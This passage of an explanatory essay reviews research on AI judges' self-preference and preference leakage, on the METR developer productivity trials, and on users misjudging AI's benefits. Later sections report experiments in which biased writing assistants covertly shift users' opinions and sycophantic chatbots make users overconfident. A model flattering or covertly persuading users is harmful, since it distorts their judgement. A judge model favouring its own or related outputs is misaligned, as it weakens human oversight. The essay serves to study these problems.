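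Self-recognition had the clearest association. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 when judges recognised their own programs and 0.72 when they didn't. The difference was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 against 0.78) and within the margin of error on IFEval.

These figures don't show that recognition causes the bias. A model might label a program as its own because the program appears correct, and pass it for the same reason. An experimenter could separate the effects of recognition and apparent correctness by telling the judge, truthfully or falsely, who wrote each program.

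Asking the judge to think longer does not reliably reduce self-preference. In Roytburg and colleagues' tests, step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference for some models and increased it for others, notably the Qwen family. Pombal and colleagues varied how much reasoning GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on IFEval. Claude's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% with even a little reasoning, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

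### Do the two studies conflict?

Two studies of self-preference in AI judges report very different figures because they measure different quantities. One attributes nearly nine-tenths of self-preference to a measurement problem, while Pombal and colleagues found a judge 20 times as lenient to itself. In the first study's terms, if 89.6 of every 100 undeserved wins would have gone to another model's bad answer anyway, the judge is 100/89.6, or about 1.12 times, as likely to favour its own. The average ratio across Pombal and colleagues' twelve judges is about 1.14 on IFEval and 1.03 on HealthBench. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but on these two benchmarks the studies agree that the average bias is small.

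Programming is the exception. Half of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1.4 on LiveCodeBench, while Roytburg and colleagues' control removed 89% of the bias in code on average. The most likely reason is the choice of models, since Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested small or older ones, and the extreme ratios belong to GPT-5 and the related GPT-oss-120B. Both studies found strong self-preference in some of their more capable models, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that capability alone doesn't produce it. Developers have since released stronger models than any of these, so a team using a newer judge should measure its self-preference on the task it will judge.

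### Mistakes that other developers' models share

One precaution against self-preference is to use a judge from another company, but how much this helps depends on whether that judge makes different mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how much more two models' mistakes overlap than would be expected from their accuracy alone. They found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, so self-preference may be an extreme case of a general preference for similar models. They also found, as the multiple-choice study of correlated errors did, that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

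Pombal and colleagues measured how much models' errors overlap when they act as judges rather than answer questions. They used criteria that all twelve models had failed, so "fail" was always the correct verdict, and compared the largest judge from each of five model families. The judges wrongly passed the same criteria more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the overlap was 0.31 on IFEval, from only 60 verdicts, and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench, from 1,850.

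These numbers are well below 1, so judges from different developers catch some of each other's mistakes. But a majority vote may not correct the mistakes they share, which is why a panel is equivalent to fewer independent judges than it has members.

In the same study, GPT-5's advantage on LiveCodeBench fell from 20 to about 4 when a panel of five judges from different families voted. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so each time the panel passed a failing solution, at least two judges from other developers must have missed the failure. The panel still favoured GPT-5, probably because the bugs in GPT-5's code are hard for all the judges to detect.

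### Judges related to the model they judge

In 2025, Dawei Li and colleagues showed that AI judges can favour the outputs of models trained on data the judges generated, a problem they named preference leakage. Developers often train new models on text that an existing model wrote, because it is cheaper than hiring people, and they may then use the existing model as the judge. The bias is hard for an outsider to spot because the two models may have different names and come from different companies.

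Judges have also been tested on other models from their own developer. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-oss-120B wrongly passed GPT-5's failures about nine times as often as those of unrelated models, and its own failures about six times as often. Part of the GPT-5 figure must be due to the subtlety of its bugs, which the panel missed too, rather than to family preference. On HealthBench, however, the Llama judges were harsher on their own family than on others.

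Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, because they were trained on similar data or on each other's outputs, and that there is no agreed way to measure how closely they are related.

### Four checks on one auditor

Some researchers accept that their evaluation looks circular and try to answer the objection. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) studied content moderation at Reddit, where both work. One model proposed removing or approving each post, and a second model audited more than 193,000 of these decisions. The second model assessed whether the written rules could justify each decision, not whether the decision was right.

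O'Herlihy and Català argue that agreement with human moderators is a poor standard, because vague rules can justify either decision. When moderators had removed a post and the model had approved it, the auditor found the model's decision defensible in about 80% of cases. But the auditor is a language model, so the 80% might reflect its leniency. They offer four checks, which they call independent.

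The first argument against bias is that an auditor that simply favoured the first model's decisions would have found few of them defensible, not 80%. This seems backwards, because such an auditor would have found nearly all of them defensible. A high figure therefore can't rule out the bias, and the check adds no independent evidence.

For the human check, 121 people rated 30 cases independently of the auditor. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's, where 1 would mean the same order. The sample of cases is small, and the check compares only their order. The correlation could still be 0.66 if the auditor called 80% of decisions defensible and people would have accepted 60%.

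In the rule experiment, the auditor assessed the same 37,286 decisions from one community three times, first with only the headings of the rules, then with short descriptions, and then with the full text. The share of cases in which it judged that the rules could support either decision fell from 18.2% to 8.8% and then 7.4%. An auditor that ignored the rules would have failed this test by giving the same figure each time. The result shows that the auditor responds to the rules, but not that it reads them correctly. The share of decisions it called defensible, the figure in dispute, rose only from 97.4% to 98.1%.

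They also report that cases the auditor labelled ambiguous had less stable scores when it repeated the audit. Both measurements come from the same model, so comparing them tests only consistency and can't detect a systematic bias.

Of the four checks, one is independent, one is partly independent, and two are not. Another test in the same work, which used planted errors, gives better evidence than most of them. The researchers reversed the correct decision in 123 cases, and the auditing system caught 115. It did worse against invented justifications, especially those that quoted a real rule and stretched its meaning.

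### Where judges and experts agree

AI judges can rank models correctly even when their scores are wrong. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 problems from their own experience, such as how to handle a works council in a German company. Experts spent more than 4,000 hours grading answers from six leading models, without knowing which model had written each answer. DeepSeek v4-Pro, which was not one of the six, graded the same answers on the same 1-to-5 scale.

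| Model | Experts' score | AI judge's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | +0.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | +0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | −0.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | −0.19 |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | −0.32 |

The AI judge ranked all six models in the same order as the experts, but its scores for the best and worst models were 1.82 points apart, compared with 1.10 for the experts. A company could have relied on the judge to choose between these models. But the scores could have misled a company deciding whether a model was good enough to use, by making the model look either better or worse than the experts found it.

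The judge also agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other. Its rank correlation with a single expert was between 0.47 and 0.51, depending on the grading method, against 0.34 to 0.43 between two experts. Arnal and colleagues think this is an artefact of the judge's more widely spread scores. But a rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, so spread can't explain much beyond the effect of having fewer ties. A simpler explanation is that each expert has personal preferences, which lower the agreement between any two experts, while the judge follows something closer to the average opinion. That would make it a useful guide to consensus but a poor guide to real problems that only a dissenting expert has noticed. Arnal and colleagues tested only one judge, so another might behave differently.

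The information an AI judge sees can matter more than which judge is used. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a chatbot that had three passages about building costs and told a user that the passages did not give the price of adding a second floor. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

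One study compared three AI judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on statements that people had already checked against source documents. Without the sources, the judges' average accuracy on good and bad statements was between 56.5% and 58.7%, where guessing gives 50%. With the sources, it was between 77.5% and 79.5%, so even the weakest judge with the sources was far more accurate than the strongest without them.

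Acting on an uninformed judge's advice can make work worse. In another of their experiments, a model revised its answers to prompts with strict formatting and content requirements, and a program measured the share of requirements met. That share rose from 84% to 87% when the model was simply told to revise, but fell to 70% when it followed feedback from a judge that had not seen the task. Feedback from a judge that saw the user's request but not the requirements lowered the share nearly as much. The writer's chatbot is in a similar position when she asks it to improve a draft without showing it what her editor asked for.

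## Experiments that compare felt gains with measured gains

An AI judge that can't see the source documents does little better than guess. People who estimate how much a tool has helped them also lack information, because they never see how the same task would have gone without it. If the writer finishes an article in three hours with her chatbot, she can only imagine how long it would have taken her alone. Researchers can supply this information for a group by having its members do some of the work without the tool. They can then compare the gains people felt with the measured gains.

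### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Before its trial with 57 developers, METR ran the best-known experiment of this type. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and help to write. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

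Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models in early 2025. Developers noted how long they spent on each task, including any changes a reviewer asked for, and typically recorded their screens.

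The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

| | Minutes with AI, for a task that takes 100 minutes without it |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

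The developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with it, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% longer. The unadjusted average times differed more, by 34%, but random assignment had happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the developers' forecasts of how long each task would take without AI. The developers made these forecasts before the tasks were assigned, so having AI could not have influenced them.

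Using the tools for many hours reduced the developers' estimate only from 24% to 20%. They were free to work without AI, so if they had noticed the delay, they could have stopped using it, and the measured difference would have been close to zero. Becker and colleagues therefore list over-optimism among the five likely causes of the slowdown.

A rival explanation is that the developers knowingly gave up some speed for comfort. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. But this trade-off doesn't explain why they reported being faster. Perhaps the work seemed quicker because it was easier. The screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, reviewing, waiting and doing nothing visible. One developer said he went on Twitter while the AI worked, and he may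 not have counted those minutes when he looked back. In Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Nate Rush, who co-led the study, says this does not fully explain the gap.

The developers were better at comparing tasks with each other. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they had forecast that it would save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. A developer could have used these forecasts to decide where to try AI, but not to decide whether it was saving time overall. Similarly, the AI judge that graded answers to business problems ranked six models correctly but gave them the wrong scores.

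### How far the slowdown can be trusted

This experiment casts doubt on self-reports but also relies partly on them, because the developers noted their own task times. But noting how long a task took is easier than estimating how long it would have taken under other conditions. Becker and colleagues also checked the notes against screen recordings. On the recorded tasks, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the developers' notes.

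The developers knew when they could use AI, and several said that being in a study had led them to overuse it. Comparing those who said they had used AI normally with the others did not clearly show whether overuse affected the results. The developers could also choose the order of their tasks, so they might have left the AI tasks for when they were tired, though none reported doing so.

Lack of practice is a more serious objection, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The slowdown stayed about the same when Becker and colleagues left out up to the first eight AI tasks each developer completed. The one developer who reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that long practice might help. After the paper appeared, a second developer wrote that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours.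 AI had slowed him down, and the combined gain for the two developers was roughly zero, but two people are too few to show whether long practice helps.

The sample is also small and unusual. These developers knew their code extremely well, and AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues state that their result does not show that AI fails to speed up most developers, and that AI might well bring large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also expected that more reliable models could reverse the result in the same setting, so the result is evidence about early-2025 tools, not the ones developers use now.

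The evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The margin of error for the slowdown starts at 2%, so the true slowdown for this group could be close to zero. But the developers' estimate of 80 minutes is far below the whole measured range of 102 to 139 minutes. Even if AI had made no difference, they would have been wrong to think it had saved them a fifth of their time.

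### The second trial loses its control group

METR began repeating the experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers came back, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects. In February 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results from more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Margin of error |
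|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer ranges include zero, so neither group clearly gained or lost time. The ranges for the first trial and the returning developers overlap only between 2% and 9%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole shift. Better tools are an obvious explanation, but other things changed too. Only ten of the 16 developers returned, and they worked on different tasks for a third of the pay. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

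The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they did not take part or withheld tasks. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

To illustrate the effect of held-back tasks, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take five hours without AI.

1. On six of them AI makes no difference. On the other four it cuts the time from five hours to one.
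2. If she uses AI for everything, she needs 34 hours instead of 50, a saving of 32%.
3. She dreads doing the four tasks by hand, so she submits only one of them, along with the six where AI makes no difference.
4. These seven tasks would take 35 hours without AI and 31 with it. However fairly the coin falls, the experiment can find a saving of only about 11%.

The experiment's result is correct for the seven tasks, but those tasks are not typical of the developer's work. Refusals to take part make the sample of developers unrepresentative in the same way. If AI cuts another developer's time on every task but she declines to join, the data will not show that she is missing.

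Abandoning tasks after the coin toss biases the comparison even for the tasks in the experiment. One participant told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Suppose a developer does submit two of these, along with ten ordinary tasks that take five hours either way, and the toss divides each kind equally. The average is 4.5 hours with AI and 7.5 without, a saving of 40%. If he never finishes the 20-hour task, the average without AI falls to five hours and the saving appears to be only 10%. METR found that some developers were less likely to complete a task if the toss assigned them to work without AI.

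All three effects make AI look less useful than it is, so METR regards its estimate as a probable lower bound. This conclusion relies on the developers' belief that AI would have helped most on the missing tasks. The first trial showed that such beliefs can be badly wrong, but its developers did know roughly which tasks suited AI better than others, and METR's conclusion depends only on that rough ranking.

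An outside analysis of the second trial's data supports this. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated that AI made the whole sample 6% faster. The figure was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. When TFD assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favourable ones in the data, the estimated speed-up rose to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a high figure and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess. The speed-up could still be higher if the missing work included tasks with much larger savings than TFD assumed, such as a 20-hour task finished in two hours, which is a saving of 90%.

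METR thinks the bias is limited, since only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected. Time has also become harder to measure. A developer may set an AI agent to work on one task and turn to another while waiting, which makes it unclear how many minutes the first task took. Some participants also said that the quality of their finished work depended on whether they had AI.

The missing developers gave up paid work rather than do without AI, which shows that people value it but not that it makes them faster. Most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor even after it had slowed them down. A trial needs people who will work both with and without the tool, and as a tool becomes more popular, those who agree to this are increasingly the ones who expect little from it. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments to bring others back.

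Money can't fully restore the comparison because, as Becker and colleagues noted in 2025, developers who use AI for a long time may lose some of their skill at working without it. They would then finish tasks faster with AI than without it, even if they were no faster with AI than they had been before they first used it. Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI can't distinguish this from a real gain, because the same developer does both sets of tasks.

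In METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a program run faster with one of two Anthropic models, chosen at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to give up AI, which avoided the problem of people refusing to work without it, and the program's running time was a clear measure of success. But because the pilot compared two models, it can't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on access to the company instead of a trial, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

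### Better scores and inflated self-ratings

AI can improve people's work and still leave them overestimating its quality. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 people 20 logic problems of the type American law schools use for admissions. Each participant had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, next to the problems and had to message it at least once about each problem.

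Participants who used ChatGPT scored about 13 out of 20 on average, roughly three points more than the 10 or so scored by people without AI. But they thought they had scored about 17, around four points more than they did. Judging by their own estimates, ChatGPT would seem to have added seven points instead of three.

The four-point overestimate is more reliable than the three-point gain. Fernandes and colleagues took their no-AI baseline from people who had answered the same 20 problems for a study published in 2021, so some of the gain could reflect differences between the two groups. The overestimate doesn't depend on the baseline, because it compares each person's estimate with that person's own score. In a second study, with 452 people, the researchers recruited their own no-AI group and paid participants for judging their performance accurately. The pattern was the same, so carelessness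 is an unlikely explanation for the overestimates.

AI may not be responsible for all four points, since people commonly overrate themselves without it. The lowest scorers on these problems tend to overrate themselves most when working without AI, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, but the pattern disappeared when people used ChatGPT. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, suggests that people judge themselves by the quality of what they produce with AI, which looks good whatever their own ability. A simpler possibility is that everyone got help from the same model, so their scores depended less on their own skill, leaving smaller differences in which the effect could appear.

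Participants who scored higher on technical knowledge in an AI literacy questionnaire were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. The questionnaire asks people to rate their own knowledge, so this doesn't show that learning about AI makes people worse judges. Someone who overrates herself on logic problems may also overrate her knowledge of AI. But the result counts against the idea that technically informed users can be trusted to assess their own gains.

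Students can make a similar mistake about what they have learned. Koch describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with almost a thousand students. Compared with a control group, those who practised mathematics with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) report in *Designing Against Deskilling* that the students did not recognise this decline. They could see how many exercises they had completed, but not how they would have done in the exam if they had practised without the tutor.

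### Using a chatbot to add 27 and 56

People also misjudge AI on tasks that take about a minute. This is more surprising than misjudging it on law-school problems, which are hard enough that people might reasonably lose track of how well they are doing. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave members of the American public 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medalist and writing a thank-you message. Their three studies, with 2,691 participants in total, compared what people expected from a chatbot, also running GPT-4o, with what happened.

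In one study, 498 people could choose whether to use the chatbot. They used it on 47% of tasks, while a separate group had said they would prefer AI help on only 33%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. This gap may overstate how badly people know their own habits. The chatbot was directly below the answer box, which made it more tempting than an option in a hypothetical question, and some participants used it only to check an answer or out of curiosity.

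The comparison of predicted and actual times is more direct. Yu and colleagues asked 600 people to predict how long the tasks would take, and randomly assigned about a thousand people to do them alone or with the chatbot.

| | Alone | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The small saving was within the margin of error. On the easier tasks, people took 70 seconds with AI and 60 without it. People predicted their unaided time well, but working with AI took twice as long as they had expected. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, and dealing with the reply took 38. Most of that time was spent typing and reading, so a more capable model would not have saved much of it.

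They also overestimated how much mental effort AI would save, for the opposite reason. They correctly predicted how hard the tasks would feel with AI but expected doing them alone to be harder than it was. AI did reduce reported effort, by 0.62 points on a 7-point scale instead of the predicted 0.90, so using it may have been worthwhile for someone who cares more about effort than time.

The design made AI look slower than it would be in ordinary use, because everyone in the AI group had to send at least one prompt, even to add two numbers. Before comparing times, Yu and colleagues removed wrong and careless answers, which made up 4.7% of answers from people working alone and 2.3% from people with AI. The chatbot may therefore have halved the share of bad answers, a benefit the times don't include. The study compares group averages rather than each person's prediction with her own time, so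 it shows that people in general expect too much but can't show that any particular person misjudged her own speed.

### Why experience does not correct the estimate

These errors may not fade with use. In the third study by Yu and colleagues, 592 people were randomly assigned to do two tasks with AI, two tasks alone, or, in a control group, no tasks. All then did two easy tasks, choosing whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although the people who chose AI took about seven seconds longer.

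This happened within a single session, so some of it may be inertia, and it is weak evidence about the effect of months of use. But the developers in METR's first trial had much more time to learn, and their estimate hardly changed. Nobody showed either group the comparison. A developer who finishes a task in two hours with AI sees that it wrote the code in seconds, but not that she would have finished in 100 minutes alone.

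Telling people how much they rely on AI, and what this means for their skills, can lead them to rely on it less and learn more. Maier and colleagues had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an AI assistant that gave full answers only on request. Between exercises, some participants saw a message about how much help they had been asking for and what this meant for their skills. Their odds of requesting a full answer fell by about half. Their odds of answering correctly in a later test without AI rose by about half, which would raise a score of 50% to about 60%. Offering points for using less help changed neither result. The experiment doesn't show whether the participants became better at judging themselves.

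### No fixed discount for self-reports

These experiments do not provide a standard amount to subtract from people's estimates of their gains. The developers thought their tasks with AI had taken about two-thirds of the time they really took, and the public expected short tasks to take half the real time. The error also changes with the task, since the developers who expected the largest savings on a task were the least wrong about the direction of the effect. METR (2026) found in a survey that its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they had these errors in mind, but nobody knows whether that made their answers more accurate.

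The gap between felt and measured gains may also have changed since these experiments. The models in the first METR trial and in the studies of logic problems and short tasks date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers can now hand over whole tasks that those models could not have finished. Developers who now report working twice as fast may therefore be right. The second METR trial would have been the best test of this, but it lost too many of the most relevant people and tasks.

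A developer who says today that AI has doubled her speed may be right, and the slowdown measured in early 2025 does not show that she is wrong. But her estimate is weak evidence, because the developers in the first trial also reported a gain after many hours of work in which AI had slowed them down. Her view of which tasks AI helps with most deserves more trust than her estimate of how much time it saves.

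## Whether using a tool changes the opinions and standards of its judge

The developers in METR's first trial misjudged how long their tasks took, but their understanding of an hour stayed the same. Standards for good writing change more easily. After a year of using a chatbot, a writer may like sentences she would once have crossed out, and her opinion of the chatbot would then depend on a taste it helped to form.

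### Should the earlier or the later self judge?

In 2013 Google started selling Google Glass, glasses with a camera and a small screen, to early users. Many people worried that wearers could secretly film strangers. Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek's *Ethics from Within* (2019) studied how people gave privacy new meanings as they argued about the device online. For example, someone who had thought of privacy as keeping her home and letters to herself might have had to decide for the first time whether it also covered her face on a bus.

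The study builds on a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't foresee its effects, and by the time they can see them, the technology is hard to change. Kudina and Verbeek add that the technology may by then have changed the values people use to judge those effects. People who judge it later therefore have more experience of it, but may rely on a standard it helped to shape. Kudina and Verbeek suggest watching how values start to shift while a technology is still new, which they present as a modest way to anticipate its effects.

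The philosopher L. A. Paul described a similar problem for individuals in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach a person something she couldn't have learned any other way and also change what she cares about. Paul's examples include having a child and, hypothetically, becoming a vampire. Suppose all your friends have become vampires and recommend it. They know what it is like and you don't, but they now judge it with a vampire's tastes. Paul argues that you can't make this choice by working out how much you would enjoy each life, only by asking whether you want to discover what the new one is like.

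A chatbot changes its user much less than that, and she can stop using it. But if she disliked a paragraph in January and likes it in December, she still has to decide which reaction to trust. If she always trusted the earlier one, she would be treating everything she has learned since as damage, but always trusting the later one would mean counting any new habit as an improvement, even one that mainly benefits the company selling the chatbot.

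To tell whether a tool has improved or corrupted its judge's standards, it helps to ask what caused the change. An editor who learns to spot repetition has improved her standard, because the repetition was always there and she can point to it. A writer who comes to like long sentences only because her chatbot writes them has a corrupted standard, even if long sentences happen to suit her readers. She would have come to like short sentences if the chatbot had written those, so her new taste reflects the tool she happened to use and is no evidence of which sentences are better.

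The two kinds of change can look the same to an observer. A commentary from the Prindle Institute, which publishes on ethics, predicted that Spectacles, a later pair of camera glasses, would cause much less concern than Google Glass. It did not settle whether there were good moral reasons for this or people had grown comfortable with being monitored.

### Suggestions that change the writer's opinion

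Researchers can separate these explanations by controlling a tool's bias. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant biased in favour of social media, some with one biased against it, and some alone. Those with an assistant were twice as likely as those without to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and significantly more likely to say that they held the same opinion. The facts about social media were the same for everyone, so the assistant's bias must have caused the difference.

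Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published two further experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They had preregistered the experiments, according to the abstract of an earlier version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote without AI help. A second saw AI suggestions of about 24 words, which favoured testing, and could accept them by pressing a key. A third read the AI's arguments as a list, then wrote without suggestions.

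On a scale from 1 to 5, the group with suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than the group that wrote alone. The average would shift by half a point if every second person moved one step. Writing with the suggestions also had a stronger effect than reading a list of the AI's arguments, so ordinary persuasion may explain some of the shift, but the arguments alone don't explain all of it.

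About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, yet their opinions were also closer to the AI's. This finding is less certain because the researchers decided who saw suggestions but not who accepted them. People who accepted none may have held different opinions from the start.

To account for differences in starting opinions, the second experiment recorded the views of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The AI leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who saw its suggestions moved towards its positions, while the control group's views did not change.

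Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of the participants who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in their views. So a judge doesn't recover her judgement just by knowing that a tool may have impaired it.

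These experiments are good evidence that a biased tool can change its users' opinions without their noticing. They are weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots, because the researchers deliberately made the AI one-sided and measured only short-term effects. The shift might grow over a year of use, or it might wear off between essays. Williams-Ceci also says that the experiments can't show why opinions shift. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the AI's arguments easier to recall.

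A similar effect can occur in simpler judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of 12 faces were more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed and in 0.3% of those where it agreed. The study also found that interacting with the AI made people's own judgements more biased, which matters because the changed answers alone might just be deference.

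### Approving text that breaks one's own rules

A user can also keep her standard but fail to apply it to the tool's work. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. One of three AI models then wrote another version from the person's paragraph, her list of reasons, or just a number showing how much she agreed with the proposal. She could edit the AI version until it reflected her opinion, and then chose which of the two she would use to explain her view to someone.

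People edited the AI version in only 23% of cases, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own in 63%. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better. A separate group of 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers how acceptable they would find various changes to how readers saw them or their text.

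| Effect of the AI version on readers' impressions | Change, in points out of 100 | Acceptability to writers, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More extreme in opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Most writers did not want to seem more extreme, yet they approved text that made them seem so. In a second study with 669 new writers, some saw disclaimers, such as a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The disclaimers had no reliable effect on how often writers edited or preferred the AI version.

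Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain the writers' choices. The writers may instead be accepting some exaggeration in return for clearer text. But a writer can believe a general warning about exaggeration and still think her own paragraph is an exception. Showing her how readers rated both versions would better test whether she knowingly accepts the exaggeration.

Alternatively, some writers' opinions may have moved towards the AI version, as in the autocomplete experiments. That version would then have reflected their new opinions better, as they said. Either way, their approval is poor evidence that the AI expressed their original opinions. Writers outside the study may be more careful when they have more to lose, but the people in this study were unusually well placed to notice the difference because each had just written her own version.

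The information scientist Mor Naaman, one of Williams-Ceci's co-authors, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he uses AI. This gives him a record to compare with the AI's text. But Röttger and colleagues' participants also had such a record, and most still preferred the AI version.

Readers' reactions don't settle which version is better either. When Röttger and colleagues measured persuasion, the AI versions changed readers' minds by an average of 1.4 points out of 100 more than the human ones. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had distorted readers' impressions most, and undetectable where it had distorted them little. A writer could therefore count the AI version as an improvement if she wants to persuade, or as a failure if she wants to represent her views accurately. She has to decide which result matters before she sees the two versions, because the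 more impressive one may sway her decision.

The researchers reduced the exaggeration by having the model write several versions and select the one predicted to stay closest to the writer's position. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers then preferred the AI version in 49% of cases, down from 59%. A developer that relied on users' approval would have a reason to keep the exaggeration.

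### Flattery and confidence

A chatbot can change how certain people are of their opinions, as well as the opinions themselves. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had people discuss divisive issues such as gun control with a chatbot. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, the study randomly assigned people to an ordinary chatbot, one told to validate their beliefs or one told to challenge them. Short conversations with flattering chatbots made people more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Flattering chatbots also led people to rate their own intelligence and empathy higher relative to the average person's.

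People saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. A high fairness rating from users may therefore only mean that the tool agreed with them.

Rathje and colleagues attribute people's more extreme views to a one-sided choice of facts rather than to flattery, and people's enjoyment to validation. A chatbot could therefore stop complimenting its users and still make them overconfident.

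*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how even a careful reasoner can become overconfident. Suppose she is trying to discover a hidden rule about number sequences and guesses "even numbers that rise by two", when the real rule is "any even numbers". She asks a chatbot for an example, and it picks 10, 12, 14 to fit her guess. Because that sequence also fits the real rule, she becomes more confident in her guess even though it is wrong.

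If she takes this for a random example of the real rule, it will seem to support her guess. If one in ten random sequences of even numbers rose by two, each example that fits her guess would multiply its odds by 10, and three examples would take her from even odds to 1,000 to 1. But like Roxanne with her gas gauge, she has collected evidence that could not have counted against her guess. The chatbot would have picked the same examples whichever rule was true, so her odds shouldn't have changed.

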